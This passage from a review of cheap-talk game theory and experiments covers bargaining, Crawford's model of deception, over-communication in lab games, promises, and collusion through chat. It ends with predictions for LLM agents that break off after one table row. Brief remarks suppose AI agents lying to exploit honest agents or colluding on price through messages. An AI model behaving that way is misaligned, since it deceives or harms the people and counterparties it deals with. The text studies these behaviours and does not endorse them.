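### Why bargainers doubt each other's limits

A bargainer who announces a reservation price (the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept) is making a claim partly about a fact and partly about future conduct. Both parts are suspect, as they are in the bicycle buyer's "I cannot go above $50".

*Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) gives an example in which honest talk would benefit both sides and still fails. The buyer will pay at most $100 with probability 0.05, $50 with probability 0.30 and $10 with probability 0.65. The seller's cost is $40 with probability 0.4 and otherwise zero. Without talk, the seller charges $50 whatever her cost. On average she earns $11.90 and the buyer gains $2.50.

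The buyer now proposes a code in which he says "B" if his limit is $50 and "A" if it is $100 or $10. After "B" the seller charges $50. After "A" she charges $100 if her cost is $40, and $10 if her cost is zero. If he follows the code, these are her best prices, and the average gains would rise to $15.60 for her and $2.70 for him.

But a buyer with a limit of $50 gains nothing by saying "B", since the price then equals his limit. Saying "A" gives him a 60% chance of paying only $10, an average gain of $24. A seller who trusted the code would make $7.20, less than if she ignored it.

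Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser study a seller who offers one good to one buyer and sets the final price. They prove that however many messages the two exchange, every equilibrium gives them the same expected payoffs as one in which the messages carry no information. Some messages may still change the price. For example, a buyer to whom the good is worth nothing can admit it, and the seller can then stop trying to sell, but neither gains anything by this.

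Talk becomes useful once there are several goods, because a buyer can then reveal what he wants without revealing how much he would pay overall, but it doesn't always help him. In another of their examples, one kind of buyer values good 1 at $492 and good 2 at $330, or $822 together. Without talk, a seller with one set of costs would offer good 2 alone for $306 to attract a different kind of buyer. The first kind of buyer could take that offer and gain $24, so the seller can charge him no more than $798 for the pair.

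Now she first asks which good he values more. He answers "good 1", so she withdraws the separate offer for good 2 and charges him the full $822. He answers truthfully because he doesn't know her costs. If she had her other, equally likely set of costs, the same answer would get him both goods for $756, a gain of $66, so answering truthfully gains him $33 on average. If he said "good 2", she would sell him only good 2, and he would gain $24.

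Averaged over all kinds of buyer, the question raises the seller's profit from $335 to $339 and lowers the buyer's gain from $15 to $11. Refusing to answer doesn't protect the buyer, because the seller can say she will treat silence as "good 1".

### The limit on any bargaining procedure

One way to make both sides honest is to keep each side's claim from affecting the price that side faces. The buyer would pay the seller's stated minimum, and the seller would receive the buyer's stated maximum. If the buyer's maximum is $90 and the seller's minimum is $60, the buyer pays $60, the seller receives $90, and a third party has to supply the missing $30.

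Suppose each side knows only its own limit, and the possible limits overlap, so that a deal may or may not be worthwhile. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no procedure can then bring about every worthwhile deal if both sides are free to walk away and nobody outside puts in money. The result also covers talking before bargaining, since that is itself a procedure. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser note that full efficiency is possible if both sides agree to a procedure before they learn their own limits, expecting to gain from it, and cannot back out later.

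*How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* applies the result to sealed offers, where the buyer and seller trade at the midpoint of their offers if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose the buyer's maximum and the seller's minimum are each equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100. In the most efficient equilibrium, the buyer offers two thirds of his maximum plus $8.33, and the seller asks for two thirds of her minimum plus $25. A buyer with a maximum of $90 offers $68.33 and a seller with a minimum of $70 asks for $71.67, so they don't trade, although a deal would have created a surplus of $20. They trade only when the surplus is at least $25, which loses about 16% of the possible gains.

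### Sounding keen

Bargainers can still learn something from talk. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, considered claims about how keen each side is to trade. Sounding keen makes serious negotiation more likely but leads to a worse price for the side that does it. A buyer willing to pay a lot has more to lose if the talks never start, so may accept the worse price.

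A small example shows when this works. The buyer's limit is equally likely to be $90 or $45, and the seller's minimum is equally likely to be $10 or $55. Each says "keen" or "not keen", and both then expect the following prices.

| | Seller: keen | Seller: not keen |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer: keen** | $50 | $60 |
| **Buyer: not keen** | $40 | no negotiation |

Suppose the seller says "keen" when her minimum is $10 and "not keen" when it is $55. A buyer with a limit of $90 who says "keen" pays $50 or $60, so he gains $40 or $30, an average of $35. If he says "not keen", he gains $50 from a keen seller and nothing from a reluctant one, an average of $25, so he does better by admitting he is keen. A buyer with a limit of $45 can't afford $50 or $60, so he says "not keen" and gains $5 half the time. The seller's choices mirror the buyer's. When both say "not keen", they are right to give up, because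 no price would suit both.

Honesty here depends on how much the reluctant side gains on price, which is $10 in the table. If it gained more than $20, as it would if the two sides split the surplus evenly, the keen buyer would do better to feign reluctance. The keen buyer would also feign reluctance if nearly all sellers were keen, since the talks would be unlikely to collapse.

This is consistent with Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, in whose model the seller sets the price alone. Talk about keenness also need not increase the total gains from trade. In the game of sealed offers with limits spread evenly from $0 to $100, the most efficient equilibrium doesn't require talk, so talk can only change who trades with whom and at what price.

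Sellers seem to face the same trade-off online. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) examined millions of bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use a round number to show that they will take less to sell faster. The theory would predict this pattern, although an asking price is more than an announcement because a buyer can usually accept it.

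### Lies that work on careful listeners

Enemies sometimes believe each other's messages even though, unlike keen buyers and sellers, they have no common interest in reaching a deal. Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) starts from the Allied invasion of France in 1944, when the Allies pretended they would attack Calais but landed in Normandy. *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* gives these payoffs for the choice of landing site, with the Allies' payoffs first.

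| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| **Allies attack Calais** | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| **Allies attack Normandy** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

The message "We will attack Calais" fails both tests. If the Germans believed it, they would defend Calais, and the Allies would then rather land in Normandy. The Allies also want the Germans to believe it precisely when it is false. One side's gain is the other's loss, so if a message helped the Germans, the Allies would do better to make it uninformative, and in equilibrium the Germans ignore it.

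In Crawford's model, some players follow simple rules that start from the literal meaning of the message. One kind of receiver believes what it hears. A sender who expects this lies, a receiver who expects the lie assumes the opposite of the message, and a sender who expects that tells the truth as a double bluff. Other players are sophisticated. They know how common each rule is and choose their best response.

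When a sophisticated German commander hears "Calais", the best defense depends on s, the share of senders of that message who attack Calais, whether from honesty or as a double bluff. The commander's expected payoff is 2s − 1 from defending Calais and 1 − 3s from defending Normandy, so defending Calais is better whenever s is above 40%. If s is 50%, the commander should defend Calais even though half the senders are lying. A sophisticated Ally who lies will then succeed against this commander as well as against one who believes every message.

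Crawford says such rational receivers are not fooled. The commander knows the odds and accepts some losses to liars, because disbelieving everyone would lose more against the other senders. In a later lecture, *Deceived while Rational*, Crawford (2019) says that such receivers allow themselves to be "deceived", putting the word in quotation marks.

The outcome depends on how common sophisticated players are. When they are rare, a sophisticated sender uses whichever message misleads the most common kind of simple receiver, and accepts the smaller win. That fits the Allies' decision to land in Normandy for a payoff of 1 rather than try for the 2 available at an undefended Calais. When sophisticated players are common, too many messages come from people who would exploit a believer, and players act as they would have without messages. A population of mostly honest AI agents would resemble the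 first case, because believing announcements would be the best policy on average and an occasional liar could profit from that.

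## Human experiments on reports with conflicting interests

Laboratory experiments have recreated the supplier and shop situation many times. One student sees a secret number and sends a free message about it to another student, who then chooses an action. The payment rule makes the sender prefer a higher action than the receiver does. The experimenter records the number, the message and the action.

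Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji ran the first direct test in *An Experimental Study of Strategic Information Transmission* (1995). The game had four possible numbers and four actions, and a sender could name one number or a run of neighbouring ones. In each session, four senders and four receivers played twelve rounds in random pairs. As the interests of senders and receivers diverged, receivers matched the number less often, as theory predicts. The game was too small to show much more. A receiver who learns nothing does equally well by choosing 2 or 3, so one who follows the messages "2" and "3" may look trusting even in a babbling equilibrium.

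### Messages that should have been empty

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, avoided this ambiguity. The secret number was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver could choose any whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned 110 points minus 10·|number − action|^1.4. The sender's formula was the same but added the bias to the number. The three main sessions had 92 participants, mostly UCLA undergraduates, who never met the same partner twice. Average earnings per session ranged from about $10 to $32, plus $5 for showing up.

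The table gives correlations, which are 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no such relation. Each cell lists the most informative equilibrium's prediction, then the actual result.

| Bias | Number and message | Message and action | Number and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
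| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0, 0.39 | 0, 0.54 | 0, 0.21 |

All three correlations fall as the bias rises. With a bias of 4, babbling is the only equilibrium, so receivers should choose 5 whatever they hear. But senders still revealed something about the number, and receivers still responded. Economists call this over-communication, meaning that senders reveal more than they would in the most informative equilibrium.

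The evidence is weaker at intermediate biases. For a bias of 2, the predicted correlation of 0.50 assumes that senders who see 3, 5, 7 or 9 name one of those numbers at random, but the theory doesn't specify their wording. If they all said "9", the equilibrium would be the same, but the predicted correlation would be 0.71, almost as high as the actual 0.73. With a bias of 4, no choice of wording would bring the predicted correlation close to the actual one.

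Senders in that condition said "9" in 332 of 580 rounds. The secret number averaged 6.0 after "9" and 2.9 after "1". After "5", it was more likely to be 1 than 5 (44% against 29%), because many senders added the bias to the secret number. Most of these messages were false, but a receiver who knew about this habit could have learned from them.

### Who gained from the messages

Receivers corrected too little for the exaggeration. Cai and Wang calculated the best reply to each message, given how senders actually behaved in their longest session.

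| Message | "1" | "3" | "5" | "7" | "9" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Average action, all rounds with a bias of 4 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

The average action was too high after every message. Receivers were credulous, giving the messages more weight than the senders' incentives justified. Over all 580 rounds, the secret number averaged 4.9 and the action 5.6. In equilibrium, a sender cannot raise the average action this way.

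Senders earned 36.9 points per round, compared with 29.5 under babbling, while receivers earned 65.8 instead of 71.6. Ordinary mistakes may explain some of the receivers' loss, since they also earned 8 points less than in equilibrium when the bias was only 0.5 and honesty was an equilibrium. The senders' gain is harder to explain by mistakes, but it did not recur in two further sessions with 80 participants and smaller penalties for missing the number. Messages in those sessions were again too informative, but receivers earned about as much as they would have under babbling, and senders earned slightly less than they would have.

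Receivers also differed widely in ways that averages don't show. Against the senders in the longest session, a receiver who took every message literally could expect 58.2 points per round. One who ignored the messages and always chose 5 could expect 71.6, and one who interpreted each message correctly could expect 76.6, so the messages did contain useful information. Always telling the truth earned senders about 25 points less per round than always saying "9", a difference of 50 cents at that session's exchange rate.

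Credulous buyers can increase the total gains from trade. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, describe an experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz (1999) in which sellers knew the quality of an asset and buyers did not. Both sides would have gained from trade if buyers had known the quality, but theory predicted that buyers would be too wary to trade. When sellers could make costless claims, buyers often believed them and bid more than the asset was worth. More trades took place and total gains rose, largely because buyers overpaid.

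### Limited reasoning

One explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead, using simple rules like those Crawford applied to the choice between Calais and Normandy. A level-0 sender tells the truth, and a level-0 receiver believes the message. A level-1 sender exaggerates to exploit believers, and a level-1 receiver corrects for that exaggeration. Level 2 responds to level 1 in the same way. Cai and Wang compared these rules with the choices of the 32 people who played 31 rounds with a bias of 4. They assigned a person to a rule if it matched more than 60% of that person's choices.

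| Rule | Sender says after seeing 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Receiver chooses after hearing 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Senders | Receivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Level 1 | 5, 7, 9, 9, 9 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Level 2 | always 9 | always 5 | 10 | 11 |
| Best reply to actual play | 7, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 2, 3, 3, 4, 6 | 4 | 9 |
| No clear rule | – | – | 8 | 6 |

Only two of the 32 were consistently honest senders. Much of the excess information came from people who exaggerated by a predictable amount.

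The fit is less impressive than it appears in the table. To reproduce the overall correlations, Cai and Wang had to guess how the unclassified people behaved. The predictions were close to the data when they assumed that these people followed level 0 half the time and chose at random otherwise. When they assumed an even mix of levels 0 and 1, the predicted correlation between number and message was 0.53, compared with 0.38 in the data. Another model, in which people understand how others behave but make random errors, came fairly close on the correlations (0.33 for number and message) but predicted that senders would earn much less than they did.

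Kartik's model of lying costs, described in section 2, also predicts that senders will exaggerate by a steady amount. We therefore cannot tell from messages alone whether a sender was thinking one step ahead or was reluctant to tell a bigger lie.

Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, looked for signs of deception in senders' eyes. Their 60 Caltech students played 45 rounds of a similar game, with numbers from 1 to 5 and a bias of 0, 1 or 2, and earned $12 to $27 plus a show-up fee. Senders nearly always told the truth when there was no bias. When there was a bias, their false messages were mostly too high, which suggests that they were deliberate. At a bias of 2, where the only equilibrium is babbling, the correlations among number, message and action were still around 0.3.

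A camera recorded which payoffs the senders looked at. They spent about five times as long on the payoffs for the true number as on those for any other number, although the receiver, who didn't know the number, had to consider every possible number. Senders whose messages fitted a given level of reasoning also tended to look at the payoffs that level requires. This is good evidence for limited reasoning because the eye movements weren't used to classify the senders.

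The evidence about guilt is less clear. Senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, but pupils respond to mental effort as well as to stress. Wang and colleagues also found that senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs told bigger lies. Their messages differed from the true number by 0.88 on average, compared with 0.71 for the other senders. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence against guilt, reasoning that people who care about the receiver would look more and lie less. But in the main version of the experiment, the tracked senders had to compare the two players' payoffs to work out the bias, so they may have looked at the receiver's payoffs to calculate the bias rather than out of concern. That version also had usable eye data from only ten senders.

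### Aversion to lying

Other experiments show more directly that people dislike lying. Gneezy (2005), as summarised in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022), found that people were less willing to lie when the lie would hurt someone else. They were also less willing to take a given division of money if they had to lie to get it, which suggests that they objected to the lie itself as well as its consequences. Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2007) likewise attributed over-communication to people's preferences rather than their reasoning.

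Researchers study honesty without a second player by asking people to report something only they can see, such as the result of a private draw, and paying them according to the report. Many lie only partially. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined new experiments with a meta-study of earlier ones from economics, psychology and sociology, and concluded that people dislike lying and also want to appear honest.

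This dislike of lying doesn't necessarily explain over-communication, because telling the truth can also be selfish, or even a way to deceive. Sutter (2009) found that a significant share of senders told the truth because they expected the receiver to disbelieve it.

Lafky and colleagues compared the two explanations in one experiment. The sender sees a colour, which is equally likely to be blue or green, and can say it is blue, green or either. The receiver then chooses X, Y or Z. The sender's payoff is listed first.

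| Receiver's choice | Colour is blue | Colour is green |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80, 80 | 30, 10 |
| Y | 10, 10 | 10, 80 |
| Z | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

In equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing and chooses Z. But a sender who sees blue and expects to be believed earns 80 by saying "blue", so self-interest is enough reason to tell the truth. A sender who sees green and expects to be believed earns 10 by saying "green", 30 by saying "blue" and 50 by saying "either", which is also true.

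To learn what players expected, the researchers put them in teams of two and had teammates send each other advice before deciding. The same players also did a private reporting task with no opponent. In some rounds of the colour game, they knew the outcome would not affect their opponent's pay.

People again over-communicated. The vast majority of truthful messages were best replies to what senders believed about receivers, although those beliefs were often wrong. Honesty in the private task only weakly predicted honesty in the game, and concern for the opponent's pay had no detectable effect. The experiment suggests that limited reasoning is the main cause of over-communication, but it cannot rule out lying aversion in cases where the truth earns more, because a sender who dislikes lying may then send the same message as a selfish one. Wood (2016) used a statistical model that allowed for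 both causes and found that each helped to explain behaviour, but limited reasoning mattered more.

### What replicates and what experience changes

Blume, Lai and Lim conclude that over-communication has appeared systematically since the earliest experiments with one sender and one receiver. They name one exception, an experiment by Cabrales and colleagues with a market for cheap-talk information, in which people communicated too little. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, also found over-communication among Taiwanese participants, in games with three possible numbers and in games with five. Findings on receivers' credulity are less consistent. Lorè and colleagues cite some work in which receivers give biased messages too much weight and other work in which they discount information too strongly.

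Practice alone does not eliminate the excess information. In Cai and Wang's 31-round session, where players saw only the results of their own rounds, the correlation between number and message was 0.24 in the first five rounds and 0.34 in the last six. In an experiment by Blume, DeJong and colleagues (2001), players played 20 rounds of a common-interest game and then 40 rounds of a game with conflicting interests, and after each round they saw how the whole group of senders had behaved. Senders became less revealing and receivers less gullible, so feedback about other people's messages may matter more than the number of rounds.

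Even so, one version of that experiment settled into a pattern that no equilibrium allows. One type of sender wanted the receiver to identify it, and a second type wanted to pass for the first. In the last five rounds, the first type always got the receiver action it liked best, because too few senders of the second type imitated it to make receivers suspicious.

Communication broke down more fully in the experiment in *Competition, Preference Uncertainty, and Jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016). Two senders with private biases reported on a whole number between −100 and 100, and they exaggerated more and more over as many as 32 rounds. Receivers did surprisingly well by averaging the two messages.

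Two senders can also help when a decision has two parts, as in Battaglini's model, where the shop asks one supplier about apples and the other about pears. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) found that receivers usually identified the truth more often with two senders than with one. Vespa and Wilson (2016) found that this worked well when each sender agreed with the receiver on one of the two parts. When they agreed only on a mixture of the two, such as the difference between the apple order and the pear order, senders exaggerated and full revelation disappeared, although in theory it should have worked just as well.

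### Small numbers, fixed sentences and students

Most of these games have only a few possible numbers, which makes different kinds of behaviour look alike. Always saying "9" is level-2 reasoning in Cai and Wang's game, but it is also consistent with babbling. The games are also a poor test of the prediction that a sender will divide the scale into intervals of increasing length, because five numbers can't be divided into many intervals.

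How much senders reveal and how often they lie also depend partly on which messages the experimenter allows. Cai and Wang's senders could only complete the sentence "The number I received is…". When Wood added messages such as "the state is 1, 2, or 3", senders conveyed more information. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2011) found that people who could make only precise statements often lied to hide an inconvenient fact. When people could make vague statements, they did that instead, and listeners failed to see what the vagueness implied. An LLM agent writing free text can be vague, change the subject or say nothing.

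The participants were mostly students playing for no more than tens of dollars, usually in abstract games about numbers. Wang and colleagues note that such a setting may make deception feel less wrong. Receivers in the standard games also know the exact size of the sender's bias, whereas a seller negotiating with an unfamiliar buyer's agent has to guess. Randomly rematching players removes most of the value of a reputation, so these results apply best to a single exchange between strangers.

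## Human experiments on promises, coordination and bargaining

A speaker who announces a plan can still break it, so experiments on announcements record both what speakers do afterwards and how listeners respond.

### One speaker or two

In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) gave pairs of players a game like Pat and Chris's, where both want to meet but each prefers a different place. Before choosing, neither player announced a plan, one did, or both did at once. In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) tested the same three conditions in a stag hunt. Two stag hunters earned 1,000 points each, a lone stag hunter earned nothing, and a rabbit hunter earned 800 whatever the partner did.

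| | No messages | One player speaks | Both speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes: players meet | 48% | 95% | 55% |
| Stag hunt: both hunt stag | 0% | 53% | 90% |

In the battle of the sexes, pairs without messages coordinated no more often than the 50% expected from tossing coins. Pairs nearly always coordinated when one player could announce a choice, but when both could, their announcements could conflict. Ellingsen and Östling note in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* that players could also stay silent, and that 27% did so when both could speak. Because a silent player lets the other lead, the 55% coordination rate with two-way messages may overstate what two compulsory announcements would achieve. Three rounds of announcements worked better than one, as Farrell's theory predicts.

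In the stag hunt, where the obstacle is the risk of hunting stag alone, players did better when both could send messages than when only one could. A lone sender gets no reply and has to guess whether the other player believed the message.

Ellingsen and Östling explain this with the levels of reasoning from section 4. A level-1 player expects the partner to choose at random. If only the level-1 player can speak, they announce "rabbits" and hunt rabbits. If only the partner can speak, the level-1 player believes an announcement of "stag" and joins the stag hunt. If both speak, even a level-1 player may hear "stag" and take the risk. The model assumes that people slightly prefer to tell the truth when a lie would gain them nothing. Without that preference, messages have no effect in the model.

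Two speakers do not always coordinate better than one. Ellingsen and Östling cite a stag hunt by Burton, Loomes and Sefton (2005) with different payoffs, where both players hunted stag 52% of the time with one speaker and 34% with two. Results in both stag hunts also varied a lot between sessions, apparently because early rounds influenced later ones.

### Speaking before or after choosing

The 1992 stag hunt did not fully test Aumann's objection, which applies when a rabbit hunter gains from persuading the partner to hunt stag. Clark, Kay and Sefton compared the 1992 payoffs with a version in which a rabbit hunter earned 900 if the partner hunted stag and 700 otherwise. When both players announced "stag", they hunted it 96% of the time with the 1992 payoffs and 50% with the new ones. Part of the drop may reflect greater risk, because a player with the new payoffs needs to be 87.5% sure that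 the partner will hunt stag, up from 80%.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, also used payoffs that met Aumann's condition, but let only one player send a message. Students in Barcelona played ten rounds, changing partners at random. Players earned 90 each if both hunted stag and 70 each if both hunted rabbit. A player who hunted rabbit while the partner hunted stag earned 80. Before choosing, the sender marked a slip of paper that began "I intend to play".

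Both players hunted stag in 86% of pairs with messages and 16% of pairs without. Speakers wrote "stag" 95% of the time, and 94% of those who did then hunted stag, so listeners were right to believe them. This contradicts Aumann's view that the message would tell the listener nothing, and supports Farrell and Rabin's suspicion that listeners could believe it.

Charness then made speakers choose their action before they wrote the message, and told the listeners so. Both players hunted stag in only 38% of pairs. Just 57% of the "stag" messages were true, but a listener needed to be about 86% sure that the speaker had chosen stag to justify hunting it too. In one group everybody hunted stag after such a message, and in another almost nobody did. Coordination was clearly worse than when speakers wrote first, but whether it was better than with no messages depends on the statistical test.

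Even here, the messages were somewhat informative. Of the 95 speakers who had already chosen rabbits, 32 admitted it, although they stood to gain by saying "stag". Aumann's argument implies that none would have admitted it.

Charness ran a prisoner's dilemma with the same procedure to check that students weren't just obeying their own slips of paper. Speakers promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept only 7 of 71 promises. Listeners rarely believed them, and both players cooperated in 2 of 90 pairs.

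### Promises in social dilemmas

Talk has worked better in most experiments on social dilemmas, where each person gains by not cooperating but everyone does better if all cooperate. In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet (2010) combined 45 estimates of how much talk increases cooperation. The average effect was 1.01 standard deviations, which is large for psychology research. It was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but 0.46 for written messages.

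Sally (1995) had earlier reviewed experiments from 1958 to 1992. Citing both reviews, *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) reports that communication raised cooperation by 40 percentage points on average. In the paper's own experiment, face-to-face talk raised cooperation by 56 points. The paper attributes about 74% of that increase to people recognising whether their partner was cooperative and acting accordingly, and the rest to promises and reduced social distance.

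The figure for written messages is more relevant to LLM agents. People who meet can judge one another by face and voice as well as by words, but any agent can write what a cooperative partner would write.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, studied written promises in a trust game. Player A can stay out, which gives both players $5, or go in and let player B choose. B can then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gives A $12 five times out of six. A sometimes gets nothing even when B rolls, so A cannot tell from a zero payoff that B was selfish. They play only once, so a selfish B would never roll, and a promise to roll should make no difference.

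In some sessions, B could first write A a free-text note. This raised the share of B players who chose to roll from 44% to 67%, and the share of A players who went in from 56% to 74%. Both players cooperated in 50% of pairs, up from 20% without notes. When staying out paid each player $7, notes from B still raised joint cooperation from 8% to 31%. Notes from A to B had no detectable effect, so the gain did not come from contact alone.

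| Both versions combined | B promised to roll | B did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| A went in | 79% | 37% |
| B chose to roll | 79% | 33% |

Going in was worth an average of $7.90 to A after a promise and $3.30 otherwise, so A players were right to distinguish between the two kinds of note. Cooperative people may be more willing to promise, so the table doesn't prove that promising made people cooperate. Comparing sessions with and without notes gives better evidence that communication changed behaviour.

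The wording of a message matters too. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let B send only a bare promise or nothing, and behaviour was much the same as with no messages. That may help explain why promises failed in the prisoner's dilemma, where speakers also filled in a form. But a similar form worked well in the stag hunt, so the payoffs must also matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody who keeps a promise may earn 10 instead of 70 if the partner defects, whereas in the trust game B's roll counts only if A has already gone in.

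### Guilt and keeping one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that people feel guilty when they let others down. Suppose B thinks that A put the chance of a roll at τ. Since a roll is worth $10 to A on average, B thinks A expects 10τ dollars. If B takes the $14, A gets nothing, and B feels guilt worth γ·10τ, where γ measures how sensitive B is to guilt. B therefore rolls if

10 > 14 − 10γτ, or γτ > 0.4

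With γ at 0.6, B rolls only if τ is above two thirds, so a promise that raised τ from 50% to 70% would give B a reason to keep it. In this account, talk can affect B's utility because it changes how B feels about the same payments.

After the players had chosen, the researchers asked B players to guess what A players had expected. When staying out paid $5 and B could send a note, the average guess was 73% among those who rolled and 45% among those who didn't. This fits the guilt explanation, but people who intend to roll may just assume that others expect it.

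The rival explanation is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever the listener expects. Charness and Dufwenberg argued against it by comparing B players who could send notes with B players who could only receive them. After controlling for B's guesses about A's expectations, they found that the two groups were about equally likely to roll. But a promise also raises those expectations, so the comparison cannot cleanly separate the two explanations.

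Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated them by switching partners. In Jena, 192 students chatted in pairs and usually promised to roll. The computer then gave one member of each pair B's choice between taking everything and rolling. It also gave half of these deciders a new partner, whose earlier chat they could read. The partners didn't know whether a switch had occurred, so a promise raised their expectations equally in both cases.

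Deciders who had made a promise rolled 73% of the time for the person they had promised, but only 54% of the time when they were switched to a partner who had received a promise from somebody else. They thought both kinds of partner expected nearly the same from them. They rolled almost as often (52%) when the new partner had received no promise. Expectations alone cannot explain this pattern, and Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own promises.

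Guilt may still play some part. *Broken Promises* found evidence mainly for guilt, and some for an aversion to lying. Reputation with the experimenters seems less important. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the 2006 experiment with a double-blind procedure, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original.

Guilt about disappointing a listener gives little protection to one who is known to be sceptical, because a speaker cannot disappoint someone who expected nothing. A dislike of breaking one's word protects sceptics too, but it may not bind a colleague or a second AI agent who takes over the negotiation.

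### Talk before bargaining

Experiments on private limits mostly use the sealed-offer game from section 3, in which the best equilibrium captures about 84% of the possible gains.

In *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, Radner and Schotter (1989) report eight experiments in which people captured a large share of the gains from trade. The participants' offers broadly followed the straight-line rules of the best equilibrium, so the theory is a reasonable guide to how people bargain without talking.

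Equilibrium theory predicts outcomes much less accurately once people can talk. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) found that talk raised efficiency above the equilibrium limit, especially when the two sides met face to face. They attribute the improvement to "dyadic" strategies, in which the two sides agree on one price that reflects both their limits. For example, the buyer with a limit of $90 and the seller with a limit of $70 who missed a deal in section 3 would trade if they first agreed on $80 and both submitted that figure.

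Once a buyer and seller have agreed on a price, neither gains by changing it. If they agree on $80, a buyer who then offers less loses the deal, and one who offers more pays more. The temptation to lie comes earlier, when they choose a price based on the limits they claim. A buyer who always claimed a limit of $75 would get better prices but lose some good deals. In *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman report 98% efficiency when bargainers could talk, which they attribute to one side disclosing something and the other responding in kind. This helps both sides only if the other side doesn't exploit the first disclosure.

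The evidence that typed chat helps bargainers is weaker. In *An Experiment on Partnership Protocols for Bilateral Trade with Incomplete Information*, Sopher and Sopher (2012) found that traders captured 73% of the gains without chat, 81% when they chatted before learning their own limits, and 70% when they chatted afterward. These are preliminary results from one session per condition, so the drop from 73% to 70% means little, but they show no sign of the large benefit seen in face-to-face bargaining.

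Traders who chatted after learning their limits did pass on information about them. Sellers asked for 0.14 points more for every extra point on the buyer's limit, and buyers offered 0.09 points more for every extra point on the seller's cost. Without talk, neither side's prices varied with the other's limit. But both sides also bargained harder after this late chat, and it didn't produce more trade. Where a deal was possible, the average asking price was 61 with late chat and 53 without talk, and the average offer was 43 with it and 49 without.

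On 23 May 2016, eBay Germany began letting people attach messages to their price offers on its desktop site but not in its mobile app. In *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues compared the two groups before and after the change. They estimated that messages reduced failed negotiations by 14% among people who used them because of the change. The benefit took time to appear, which suggests that people had to learn what to write. Messages can include details about the item or delivery, so the improvement need not have come from claims about price limits.

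### Talk between rival sellers

Talking can help rivals collude when they meet repeatedly. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had groups of two to eight sellers compete on price, with and without the chance to chat. Talking raised profits for groups of every size, and the increase was largest for medium-sized groups. Pairs can sometimes keep prices high without talking, while large groups may struggle to do so even when they talk. Groups that had colluded kept colluding after the researchers switched the chat off.

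Because of that persistence, removing the channel halfway through an experiment on LLM agents doesn't show how the sellers would have priced had they never talked. They already have a shared plan, so a separate group that never talks is a better comparison.

In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) studied which messages helped sellers collude. The sellers set prices and then played a second game in which they could punish a partner who had undercut them. Credible threats to punish cheating helped most, and promises to keep prices high also helped. When players could send only a limited set of messages, credible threats disappeared, even though the set included threats of punishment.

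In the experiment, talking after someone cheated made collusion easier, although in theory it might weaken collusion by making forgiveness easy. People may dislike being told off, so a reproach could punish a cheat without the cost of a price war.

Standard theory shows how patient sellers must be for collusion to be possible, but not whether they will collude. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, derives a separate patience threshold for players who can talk before they play, which leads to different predictions about cooperation.

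### Predictions for LLM agents

LLM agents have learned from human writing, so they may copy human habits, including exaggeration and promise-keeping. Honesty training should make their reports more informative and their promises more reliable, but it may also make them too willing to believe others. An instruction to maximise profit should have the opposite effects. The predictions below assume neutral instructions unless stated otherwise. The human results for reports come from section 4.

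| Situation | Equilibrium prediction | Human result | Expectation for LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports under aligned interests | Full honesty is possible, and so is babbling | Senders nearly always tell the truth, and receivers mostly follow | Honest reports that receivers follow. Failures would suggest that the agent misunderstood the game |
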